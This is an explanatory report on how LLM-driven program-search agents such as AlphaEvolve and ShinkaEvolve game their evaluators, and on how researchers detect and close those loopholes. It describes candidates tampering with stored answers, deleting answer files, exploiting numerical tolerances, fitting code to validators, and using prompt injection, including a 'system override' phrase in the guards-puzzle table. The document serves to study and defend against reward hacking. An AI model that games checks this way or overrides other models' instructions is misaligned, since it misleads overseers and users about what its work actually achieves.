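# How program-search agents game benchmark scores, and how evaluators detect and exclude the results

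## How automated program search works and where its scores come from

In automated program search, software writes many programs to solve a problem, runs them, scores the results and uses the scores to write better programs. In current systems, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, writes the programs. Researchers have used the method to find new mathematical constructions, ways to multiply matrices with less computation, and better schedules for data centres. The search keeps whatever scores well, and some programs score well without doing what the designers intended. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

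In this report, a search agent is the whole system that writes, scores and rewrites programs, and each program it proposes is a candidate. The evaluator is the code that runs a candidate and returns its score. The harness is everything around the candidate while it runs: files, timers, memory, permissions and the evaluator. The specification is the task as people give it to the search agent, meaning the instructions, constraints, tests and scoring formula.

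Four search agents matter most in this report. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers built in 2023, evolves a single short Python function and draws millions of samples from a small language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, edits whole files in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples and can spend hours evaluating one candidate (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Google released it to outside users in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025). OpenEvolve is a similar open-source system that researchers often use as a baseline. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, aims to find good programs with far fewer evaluations.

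### The loop, with 26 circles

In one geometry puzzle, the goal is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A simple first attempt puts 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fits the last circle into a gap between four others, for a total of about 2.541. The best evolved programs reach about 2.636.

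A search agent gets there by repeating five steps:

1. It picks a parent from its database of earlier programs, and usually a few more programs as inspiration. At the start the database holds only what a person put there, which can be as crude as a fixed placement of tiny circles.
2. It builds a prompt containing the task, the parent's code and score, and the other programs with their scores.
3. The language model replies with a change. Often this is a block of old code to find and a block of new code to put in its place; sometimes it is a complete rewrite.
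4. The agent applies the change, which yields a child program, and the evaluator runs the child and returns a score.
5. The child goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

ShinkaEvolve's published run on this puzzle lasted 150 iterations. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports fast early gains, as the programs got better at setting radii, followed by a long stretch of small gains. The winning program starts the circles in a spiral, adds some at the corners and edges, and then alternates between numerical refinement and random changes that get it out of dead ends.

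The winner is therefore a program that searches for packings, not a packing itself. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, mostly used AlphaEvolve this way. Each candidate program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. This uses model calls efficiently, since one call can set off millions of trials that each take far less compute. It also means that the evaluator runs unfamiliar code, which can do more than a list of coordinates can.

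### Where the score comes from

Only the evaluator ties the loop to the problem, and a person usually writes it. The one in *EvoAlloc* (2026) checks that the circles stay inside the square and do not overlap, computes the radii and returns the total. With $C_i$ for the centre of circle $i$, at coordinates $(x_i, y_i)$, and $r_i$ for its radius, the rules are

$$r_i + r_j \le \lVert C_i - C_j \rVert \quad\text{and}\quad r_i \le \min(x_i,\; y_i,\; 1-x_i,\; 1-y_i).$$

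The first rule covers 325 pairs of circles and the second the four walls. *ExpEvolve* (2026) also uses a variant in which the program proposes only the centres, and a standard optimisation routine computes the largest radii that fit. If that routine runs inside the evaluator, a candidate cannot report radii that are too big.

Circle packing is among the easiest problems to score. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a mathematical problem for AlphaEvolve, though they call the choice of verifier critical to the results. Other problems can take far longer to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Some qualities, such as a program's simplicity, cannot be expressed as a formula, so AlphaEvolve lets users add a grade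 from a separate language model, called an LLM judge.

The evaluator can affect a score more than the search method does. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reformulated one of AlphaEvolve's problems, an inequality where lower scores are better. Every search method tested then reached 0.3482, improving on AlphaEvolve's 0.3521. On circle packing, where higher scores are better, a simple method that shows the model a few randomly chosen earlier programs that worked scored 2.63590, compared with 2.63586 for AlphaEvolve and 2.63598 for ShinkaEvolve.

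### True value, score and error

Some notation makes the trouble easier to state. For a candidate $p$, let $U(p)$ be its value under the true objective, which is what the people who set the task want. Let $V(p)$ be the score that the evaluator returns. The error is the difference:

$$E(p) = V(p) - U(p).$$

A positive error means the score overstates the candidate's quality. The search agent receives only $V$. People rarely know $U$ exactly either; if they did, they would use it as the score.

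Suppose a circle-packing evaluator lets circles overlap each other or the wall by up to 0.00001, to allow for rounding. A candidate can then add half of that allowance to every radius and still pass. Across 26 circles the gain is 0.00013. Take $U$ to be the total after trimming that excess so that the circles truly fit, and the gain is pure error. It is tiny, but the whole gap between the AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve scores above is 0.00012. (The sum shows how thin the margins are. It is not an account of how either system got its number.)

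Now let the search pick a winner. Call the candidate with the highest score $w$ and the candidate with the highest true value $b$. Because $w$ won, $V(w) \ge V(b)$. Writing each score as true value plus error and rearranging gives

$$E(w) - E(b) \;\ge\; U(b) - U(w) \;\ge\; 0.$$

In words, the winner's error is at least as large as the truly best candidate's error plus any true value lost by choosing the wrong candidate. This holds without any assumption about probability. Errors do harm only when they differ between candidates, because selection then favours the candidates they help. An error that is the same for every candidate cancels out of the comparison.

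Scores can be wrong even when no program exploits the benchmark. Gideoni and colleagues found that when a search scores candidates on about a hundred exam questions, differences in luck are large enough that it tends to choose mediocre ones. If true value and error are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average score is error.

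Exploits produce a different pattern of error, which is zero for nearly every candidate and large for a few. Longer searches are more likely to find one. If one candidate in a thousand games the evaluator, a search that tries 1,000 independent candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does, and a search that tries 5,000 has a chance above 99%. When an exploit raises the score more than honest improvement does, a single such candidate is enough to take first place.

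### How a gamed candidate spreads

Those figures assume that candidates are independent, but in an evolutionary search they are not, because a high scorer becomes a parent and its children start from its code.

ShinkaEvolve's simplest selection rule shows how strong the effect can be. The agent ranks programs by score, with rank 1 for the best, and picks the program of rank $r_i$ with probability

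$$p_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j} r_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the rule favours top-ranked programs. At $\alpha = 0$, every program has the same chance. The ShinkaEvolve runs in *ExpEvolve* used an archive of 40 programs. If these are treated as one population, the top program has a 23% chance of becoming the next parent at $\alpha = 1$, against 2.5% at $\alpha = 0$. If it stays on top for ten rounds at $\alpha = 1$, it has about a 93% chance of having at least one child.

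Lange and colleagues prefer another rule, which limits this somewhat. It multiplies a performance weight, which levels off for very high scores, by $1/(1+N)$, where $N$ is the number of children a program already has. A gamed program therefore becomes less likely to be chosen as a parent once it has a few children. But each child that inherits the exploit starts with a high score and no children, so its weight is close to the maximum. As these children accumulate, programs with the exploit can make up a growing share of the parents chosen, even though the original is chosen less often.

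In ShinkaEvolve, an exploit can spread beyond the descendants of the program that introduced it. The agent puts top-scoring programs into prompts as inspiration, so a model can copy an exploit from a program it is not editing. Another model call periodically summarises what the successful programs have in common and adds recommendations to later prompts. The agent also sends more requests to whichever language model has produced the largest score gains, which would favour a model that happened to find an exploit. Separate subpopulations, called islands, slow the spread, though programs sometimes migrate between them.

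The best program in a search tends to have few ancestors. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected traces from 121 search runs of 100 rounds each, with a full record of each run's programs, scores, parentage, prompts and logs. The chain from the final best program back to the starting one had a median depth of six on mathematical tasks and four on competitive programming, so a single ancestor with a gamed score can account for much of the final score. The paper also found that public scores can be a misleading guide to results on private tests.

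Gideoni and colleagues' simplest baseline asks the model for a new program every time, so candidates don't inherit code from parents. A candidate that games the score could still win such a search, but it couldn't pass its exploit on to later candidates.

### From GenProg to "AI Finds A Way"

Automated program search is older than language models. GenProg, first published in 2009, repaired bugs in C programs by copying, deleting and reordering existing code. It scored each repaired program by the number of tests it passed, using what evolutionary computing usually calls a fitness function.

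Weimer's *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program always output an empty list, which contains nothing out of order, so $V$ was perfect even though $U$ was zero. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories from evolutionary computing, retells the case.

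Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, gave other examples. A web server had a security hole in the function that receives data from users, but none of its five tests ran that function, and GenProg removed it. Adding a sixth test was enough to produce a good repair. In another experiment, the tests compared a program's output with a file of trusted answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and output nothing.

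In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain that tests are a partial specification, so some program will always pass them while failing the full specification. However, an ugly repair can still have a high $U$. They describe a GenProg repair that fixed a vulnerability in the web language PHP by disabling part of a text-replacement function. When researchers replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of responses that changed was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

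In *AI Finds A Way*, the successor to the 2018 collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection is good evidence that such cases occur, but it doesn't show how often.

The collection's most relevant account comes from Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch. He said that asking a model for code and then executing it seems particularly prone to reward hacking. FunSearch candidates altered their own input arguments and global variables. Some returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, and others returned vectors with identical entries, which triggered edge cases in the scoring. One found where in memory the evaluator kept the correct answer and changed it to something easier to match.

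The collection also includes an observed case of an exploit spreading through a search, though the candidates were prompts, not programs. Rainbow Teaming is an evolutionary search for prompts that make a language model produce unsafe replies. Its evaluator was a classifier that estimated how likely each reply was to be unsafe. The search drifted into prompts so odd that the classifier marked harmless replies as unsafe. Because the search kept and varied its high scorers, the archive filled up with prompts that did not produce unsafe replies. The researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares replies with one another, which was more robust.

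A puzzle-writing system called ACES had a similar problem with an LLM judge. One model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required, so that the system could fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of skills. The first model began adding comments at the top of its code that listed impressive skills the code did not use. The labeller copied these skills into its labels, and most of the archive's slots filled with mislabelled puzzles. The researchers fixed the problem by hiding the comments from the labeller.

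## What counts as gaming and what is legitimate optimisation

GenProg's sorting program, which always output an empty list, is clearly gaming because nobody wanted such a program. Other cases are harder to judge. A circle-packing program might contain only the coordinates of 26 circles, with no method for finding them. A search might produce a database that is very fast on one company's queries and slow on everyone else's. The people who set the task might welcome either result or feel cheated by it.

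Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their example is a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. Researchers use at least three criteria to apply this definition to a particular program: whether the solution breaks a stated rule, whether it defeats the task-setter's intention, and whether its gain vanishes when the workload or tests change.

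### Three criteria and where they fail

Under the rule criterion, a solution counts as gaming if it breaks a constraint stated in the specification. This criterion is the easiest to apply, but it misses any exploit that nobody thought to forbid, such as GenProg's empty list.

The rule criterion can also give the wrong verdict. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built coding tasks in which one of the unit tests has a wrong expected answer. The model is told to write code that passes the tests, so passing all of them follows the instructions, yet the researchers count it as gaming. (The model can instead fail the bad test or enter a command to give up.) Conversely, the circle-packing prompt in *SeaEvo* (2026) calls for code that puts each circle in a specific position, "rather than an iterative search algorithm".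 A program that ran a search anyway and returned a better packing would have broken a stated instruction, but it's hard to see who would have been harmed.

The intention criterion comes from the same work by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. It counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. This gives the right answer for the empty list and the bad unit test. Taken literally, though, it also counts good surprises as gaming, and people run program searches partly to be surprised. So "unintended" has to mean unwanted, not just unforeseen. For example, Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle meant as an exercise in maximising average winnings. Within minutes, the search found an excellent solution that nobody had planned for, a set of questions that wins the top prize every time.

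People often haven't decided what they want until an odd solution forces them to. An evaluator can't look up what was intended, so somebody has to judge whether the solution counts as gaming.

Under the change criterion, a solution is gamed if its gain disappears when someone replaces the scored workload or tests with equivalent ones. The criterion's advantage is that anyone can test it by experiment, but honest work can fail it. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a replay of 740 reference patches, the benchmarks' own solutions, on four cloud machines. Only 11 of 140 tasks in the SWE-Perf benchmark and 39 of 102 in GSO kept their original evidence of validity in every replay. Nobody suspects the reference patches of cheating, but performance gains often depend on the machine.

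Gamed solutions can also pass this criterion. An empty output list counts as sorted whatever the input, so testing with new lists would never expose it. The criterion doesn't specify whether to change the inputs or the evaluator, and the two changes test different things.

Whether a program has gamed its score can depend on what counts as an equivalent test. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program to solve a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on square grids of any size $n$, but they scored it only where $n$ is a perfect square. The search found programs that used the fewest possible tiles on those grids, but one of them performed inconsistently on other sizes. That program fails as a general method. However, the Olympiad asked about a 2025 × 2025 grid, and 2025 is $45^2$, so the program's tiling is optimal for the original question.

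Of the three criteria, intention comes closest to what people mean by gaming. A stated rule is an intention written down so that a program can check it, and a changed workload gives evidence about whether a solution does what people wanted, but either can be wrong in a particular case.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It avoids the question of what anyone intended by treating the true objective as a function that already exists. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it can expect. Two reward functions, with expected totals $J_1$ and $J_2$, are hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

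$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The proxy $J_1$, the score people actually use, is hackable with respect to the true reward $J_2$ if switching from one policy to another can raise $J_1$ while lowering $J_2$. In program search, candidates correspond to policies, $V$ to $J_1$ and $U$ to $J_2$.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. A policy that cleans the bedroom and kitchen has a true value of 2 and a score of 0. A policy that cleans only the attic has a true value of 1 and a score of 1. The worse policy gets the higher score, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because it produces some ties but never reverses the true order.

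The circle-packing evaluator with a small overlap allowance can be hacked in the same way. A packing with no overlaps that scores 2.63590 ranks below one whose true value is 2.63580 but which gains 0.00013 from overlaps, for a score of 2.63593.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies includes every policy, even those that choose actions at random, an unhackable proxy must rank policies exactly as the true reward does, unless the proxy or the true reward is constant, which makes the proxy useless. For a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist. A search run compares finitely many candidates, so the first result doesn't apply directly. But each new program enlarges the set, and a score that ranked the first thousand candidates safely can fail on the next.

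The definition has limits, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It ignores how large a reversal is, so a tiny one counts as much as a disastrous one, and it ignores how likely a search is to reach the bad policy. It is also symmetric, so a policy with a low score and a high true value makes a proxy hackable too, although optimisation would rarely find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition covers only whether a pair of functions makes hacking possible, so it can't settle whether a given winner is gamed.

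*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by outcomes. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this less strict than the 2022 definition. For program search, the natural base would be the starting program, which is easy to beat. A packing with illegal overlaps is still far better than the crude grid of circles a starting program might produce, so it would not count as hacking.

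### When the object is the goal

In circle packing, a program that prints stored coordinates is often legitimate, even though it looks like cheating, because people want the packing itself.

Packomania, a public table of the best known circle packings, works on this basis. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a search that set ten records there, for packings of between 101 and 114 circles, by margins of 2.4% to 5.4%. A checker that shared no code with the candidates allowed no overlap at all and recomputed every total. Once a packing passes these checks, how it was found doesn't affect its value.

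The records are real, but they are weak evidence of what the language model can discover. In Sander's own log, the simple starting program beat all ten old records before the model had changed a line. The model's changes then raised the total across the twelve sizes tested by about 1%.

A search agent with web access can score well by reusing published work. In *EvoDuet*, Jeong, Kang and colleagues (2026) let a search agent look for useful documents while it worked. In 55 of 82 runs it borrowed a method from something it had read, and in 6 it reused a published solution. On a number-theory problem posed by Paul Erdős, where lower is better, it reached 0.380859, ahead of the 0.380868 listed as the previous best, by refining a published construction that already scored 0.380859 to six decimal places. Jeong and colleagues disclose the reuse and document the sources, so the result is fair as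 mathematics, but using the comparison to measure discovery gives the agent credit for somebody else's work.

Different starting points can make results hard to compare, even without web access. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) notes that the search agent ThetaEvolve started its circle-packing run from AlphaEvolve's packing and ended with a very similar one, while AlphaEvolve had started from scratch.

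The same stored coordinates can be acceptable in one study and count as gaming in another. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) uses the 26-circle puzzle to compare how well systems discover algorithms, and lists hard-coding expected outputs as a way to hack an evaluation. When Georgiev and colleagues want one good object, they accept any program that finds it. In what they call generalizer mode, they want a program that works for every $n$, so a table of stored answers would defeat the purpose.

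### Code fitted to the validator

Gaming is harder to tell from legitimate optimisation when the task is to make code faster. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents twelve working but deliberately slow programs and asked for faster versions. The score is the speedup, which is the old running time divided by the new. After the first round, a few speedups looked suspiciously high. The largest logged in the audited cases was 492.8 times, while the largest that passed verification anywhere in the benchmark was about 23.5 times.

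The researchers read the records of those runs. In the case they describe most fully, the agent inferred the benchmark's structure from how the validator ran the program, then rewrote the source code to fit that structure without changing the validation code.

This closely resembles profile-guided optimisation, a standard technique in which developers record how a program behaves on typical inputs and tune it for them. Cui and colleagues distinguish the two by what the agent treats as part of the solution. A developer uses a profile to learn which parts of a program take the most time, whereas the agent built the benchmark's inputs, validation procedure or expected outputs into its solution.

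For example, one rule they later added requires a dictionary lookup to return the stored value rather than compute it from the key. If a benchmark's stored values follow a pattern, code can compute them without storing anything and still pass, but it would return wrong answers to anyone who stored other values. Ordinary profile-guided optimisation may make rare inputs slow to process, but the results are still correct.

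A program can be correct on all inputs but fast only on the benchmark's inputs, so correctness alone doesn't always separate gaming from legitimate optimisation. Cui and colleagues accept that tuning for one fixed workload can be sound engineering, and conclude that benchmark designers have to decide whether to measure speed on that workload or a general ability to optimise. A single expert reviewed their suspicious cases, so another reviewer might have classified some of them differently.

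An agent that games a task may also be able to do it legitimately. On a sparse-solver task, two agents used the same kind of shortcut. When the affected tasks were rerun with explicit rules against shortcuts, one of these agents still achieved a 13.1x speedup on the sparse-solver task, and the other achieved none.

### The leaking oracle

Georgiev and colleagues also let AlphaEvolve's candidate programs call language models while they ran. In one experiment, the programs had to guess hidden mathematical functions. A correct guess earned 1,000 units of play money. A program could pay 1 unit to evaluate the function at a point, or 10 units to ask a simple question of an oracle, a language model that knew the function. Five wrong guesses ended the game.

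Scoring one program took hundreds of oracle calls, so the researchers used a very cheap model as the oracle and told it never to reveal the function completely. Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones phrased their questions so that the oracle revealed the formula in its reply, for instance by saying that it was easy to decide whether $1/(x+6)$ was periodic. From then on, the best programs were those that got the oracle to leak the formula fastest.

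The rule criterion is hard to apply here, because the ban on revealing the function applied to the oracle and not to the programs. Testing on new hidden functions wouldn't have exposed the trick either, since it worked on whatever function the oracle knew. But the researchers clearly intended the programs to infer a function from clues. They restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". That stopped the leak, but the cheap model often gave wrong answers, and the resulting programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

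### Three guards and a system override

The logic puzzle with the unexpected perfect solution has three guards and three doors. The angel always tells the truth, the devil always lies, and the gatekeeper tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The doors hide \$0, \$100 and \$110. A program may ask two yes/no questions before it opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

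The perfect strategy uses a nested question: "If I asked you whether the \$110 is behind Door A, would you say yes?" A liar would lie about the lie, so every guard ends up giving the true answer. With guards who play their parts properly, this wins \$110 every time. It scored only \$83, because the cheap models got confused. The search then tried other wordings, and Georgiev and colleagues report these results:

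| What the question did | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Asked the nested question | \$83 |
| Asked it in a different word order | \$93 |
| Told the guard to listen carefully, then asked it | \$94 |
| Asked directly where the prize was, as an "objective fact-check" | \$96 |
| Asked directly, telling the guard to answer as the angel would | \$98 |
| Claimed a system error that required truthful answers | \$103 |
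| Announced a system override that suspended the guard's personality | \$110 |

Georgiev and colleagues say the honest attempts end at \$94 and the tricks begin after it. The generated code supports this view because it includes a comment proposing "prompt injection", meaning text that overrides a model's instructions.

The distinction holds without that comment. If the guards never slipped out of their roles, all three nested questions would win \$110, so their scores understate how good they are. The four direct questions would do much worse. A program that asks one such guard directly about Door A and then, if necessary, about Door B, and believes the answers, would win about \$77 on average. The error $E$ between score and true value is $-16$ for the last nested question and about $+19$ for the first direct one. The early rewordings helped the guards play their roles, but the later ones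 worked only because the guards stopped doing so.

The change criterion does not capture this difference. Perfect guards would eliminate both the gain from clearer wording and the gain from the override, because the original question would already win every time. The rule criterion does not capture it either, since every version is a yes/no question. Even under the intention criterion, the verdict depends on what people intended. For someone who wanted to know how to get the truth out of badly instructed chatbots, the override is the best answer in the table.

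### Formula, test subset and measurement

Gamed solutions also differ in what they exploit, and that determines the fix. Some, like the empty list and the overlapping circles, exploit the formula. The evaluator runs exactly as designed but still rewards the wrong thing. More test cases of the same sort won't help, so someone has to change what the evaluator checks.

Other solutions exploit the test subset, doing well on the cases used for scoring during the search and worse on the rest. An example is a dictionary lookup that computes its values from a pattern in the benchmark. Held-out tests can reveal these solutions if they differ from the scored cases in the feature being exploited.

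The remaining kind interferes with the measurement. The FunSearch candidate that changed the correct answer in memory and the GenProg program that deleted the file of trusted answers both did this. In PERFOPT-Bench, one agent reached a 110-fold speedup by substituting a build artifact (a file produced when the program is compiled), and the researchers threw the result out. Evaluators usually respond by keeping candidates away from the parts of the harness that produce the score.

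A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* makes a similar division between capturing the task in a reward function, making correct assumptions about the environment, and stopping the agent from tampering with the reward. Skalse and colleagues warn that the border between tampering and other gaming is imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering, and any tampering it left unpunished would then be a fault in the reward function. The override in the guards puzzle is hard to classify for this reason. It interfered with the measurement, since the guards were part of the evaluator and it changed how they behaved, but the program did this by asking a question, the only action the puzzle allowed.

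## Exploiting the scoring formula

In their mathematical experiments, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring, which they called a "cheating phenomenon". A formula can leave loopholes when it allows for rounding, checks a continuous condition at only a few points, adds together different kinds of quantities, penalizes a broken rule instead of rejecting the result, or omits a requirement.

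### Numerical tolerance

Computers usually store numbers to about 16 digits, so two distances that are mathematically equal often differ slightly when computed. Evaluators therefore accept a small mismatch, called the tolerance.

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. Georgiev's team asked AlphaEvolve to find a counterexample, which would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. Tao (2025), a member of the team, reports in the blog post *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that the first evaluator accepted distances that agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place.

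The triangle inequality explains why this passes. Suppose several points lie within a distance $r$ of a centre $c$. For any vertex $v$ and any point $p$ in the cluster,

$$\lVert v-c\rVert - r \;\le\; \lVert v-p\rVert \;\le\; \lVert v-c\rVert + r.$$

The distances from $v$ to the cluster therefore lie in a range of width $2r$. If the evaluator treats distances as equal when they differ by less than $\tau$, any cluster with $r$ below $\tau/2$ works. Five points are enough because the inequality holds wherever $v$ is, so a vertex outside the cluster can use any four of them and a vertex inside can use the other four. The points can lie on a tiny arc, which keeps the polygon convex.

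A stricter tolerance barely helps, since the search can shrink the cluster to match. The polygon is worthless as a counterexample at any size.

In circle packing, by contrast, a small tolerance can raise the score only slightly. The *ThetaEvolve* paper (2025) notes that OpenEvolve's evaluator has a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, ShinkaEvolve's has $10^{-7}$, and AlphaEvolve's has none. Any packing that passes with tolerance $\tau$ becomes valid if every radius shrinks by $\tau$, so with 26 circles the score is at most $26\tau$ too high. For ShinkaEvolve that is 0.0000026, about 2% of its lead over AlphaEvolve. Lange and colleagues found that they could make their packing exact by subtracting $10^{-8}$ from each radius, and ShinkaEvolve still reached 2.635978 under AlphaEvolve's exact checking code. They recommend searching with the looser rule and correcting the result afterwards.

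No such correction exists for the clustered polygon, so Georgiev and colleagues changed the score. They rescaled each polygon to the same overall width, measured how far the four best-matching distances were from equal, and divided that error by the square of the shortest side. Dividing by the side itself would still have rewarded clustering. If two clusters are one unit apart and each is spread out at right angles to the line between them, a point $x$ away from the middle of its cluster is $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ from the middle of the other, or about $1+x^2/2$. Making the clusters ten times smaller therefore cuts the mismatch a hundredfold but the side length only tenfold. The square of the side shrinks as fast as the mismatch, so the search gains nothing by squeezing points closer. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance, which mathematicians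 already knew to be possible, but none with four.

The team took a similar precaution when it asked for seven infinite cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. The search could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders, so the team required every contact to fall inside a cube with sides of length 100.

### Continuous conditions, finite checks

Some requirements cover infinitely many points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function

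$$f(x) = -\sin^2(100\pi x)$$

is exactly zero at all 101 of these points and negative everywhere between them. Doubling the number of points defeats this function but not $-\sin^2(200\pi x)$. Georgiev and colleagues name checks like this one, where a few points stand in for a condition such as positivity, as a cause of the cheating they saw.

Integrals have the same weakness, because a computer usually estimates them from sampled values. In the first problem the team tried, the aim was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap for any shift between 0 and 1, divided by the square of the function's total size. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited errors in the numerical integration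 to score above that limit. If the limit had not been known, such a score could have been mistaken for a discovery.

Looking back, the researchers say they would allow only bounded step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. This closes the gap because the overlap between two such functions changes linearly as one slides past the other by a single step. The smallest overlap must then occur at a whole number of steps, where the evaluator can compute it with a finite sum.

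The moving sofa problem asks for the flat shape of largest area that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. The shape must stay inside the corridor at every moment of a continuous motion. The largest possible area is about 2.2195, the area of a shape known as Gerver's sofa. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of movements and rotations. The evaluator started with a sofa that filled the corridor and cut away whatever left the corridor along that path.

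If the evaluator checked only the listed positions, a candidate could score well by listing very few. A straight bar of width 1 and any length would pass with one position before the corner and one after it, even though a long bar could never make the turn. Tao calls such errors "clipping" artefacts, after the video game term for objects passing through walls. To prevent them, the team wrote a conservative score that counted only the parts of the sofa they could prove stayed inside the corridor at all times.

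One way to get such a proof is to limit the movement between checks. If no part of the sofa moves more than a distance $\delta$ between checks, a part that is more than $\delta$ from every wall at each check cannot have crossed one in between. Georgiev and colleagues studied a three-dimensional version, with a corridor that turns twice in different planes. They represented the sofa as a cloud of points, smoothed the path into very small movements and counted only the cells that stayed inside the corridor throughout.

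Under these rules, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the area of Gerver's sofa. Its three-dimensional sofa has a proven volume of at least 1.81, and the team estimates the true volume at 1.84. The caution therefore lowered the figure by about 1.6%, but it is still higher than the volumes of the two earlier designs, roughly 1.74 and 1.77.

### Weighted sums

Most engineering tasks have several goals, which the evaluator has to combine into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which the weights determine how much a gain on one goal can offset a loss on another. Google Cloud warns in its AlphaEvolve user documentation that when the score is $w_1S_1 + w_2S_2 + w_3S_3$, the search may improve only $S_2$ because it is easy to raise.

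When a score combines goals with different scales, a program can easily make up for failing at one goal by doing well on another. Say a score adds accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, to speedup, which has no upper limit. A program that is always wrong but runs three times as fast scores 3, while a program with accuracy 0.9 and no speedup (a factor of 1) scores only 1.9.

Google Cloud recommends putting the quantities on comparable scales first, for instance by dividing each by its starting value so that they all begin at 1. Their scales can still diverge during the search, because accuracy that starts at 0.9 can rise by only a ninth, while speed might rise a hundredfold. Google Cloud also suggests lowering the weight of whichever quantity comes to dominate the score, which it says may need two or three trial runs. A longer run may still find ways to raise the score by trading one quantity for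 another that the trial runs did not find.

A weighted sum is safe when one goal can never outweigh another. Google Cloud gives the example of a program that plays matches in a tournament:

$$\text{score} = \text{matches won} + w \times \frac{\text{points scored}}{\text{points possible}}, \qquad w < 1.$$

The fraction never exceeds 1, so points can separate programs that won equally many matches but can never make up for a lost match.

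Few engineering goals can be clearly ranked by importance. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve and two other search agents on ten computer-systems problems. For one problem, spreading work across processors, they gave equal weight to how evenly the program spread the work and how fast it decided where to put it. They say they struggled to choose those weights.

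Another of their tasks was to reorder a table so that a language model reading it could reuse more of its earlier computation. The score was 0.95 times the reuse rate plus $0.05/(1+\text{runtime})$, so greater speed could offset a loss of at most 5.3 percentage points of reuse. The winning program ran about three times as fast as the published method and kept a similar reuse rate.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that researchers might not have to choose weights in advance. Future systems could instead show researchers pairs of solutions and infer the weights from the ones they prefer.

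### Soft penalties

Many evaluators let a candidate break a rule at a price. If $S$ measures quality, $P$ measures how badly the candidate breaks the rule and $w$ is the weight of the penalty, the score is

$$V = S - wP.$$

An honest program with $S = 80$ and $P = 0$ scores 80. A violating program with $S = 100$ and $P = 4$ scores $100 - 4w$, which is higher whenever $w$ is below 5. It scores 88 at $w = 3$ and 60 at $w = 10$.

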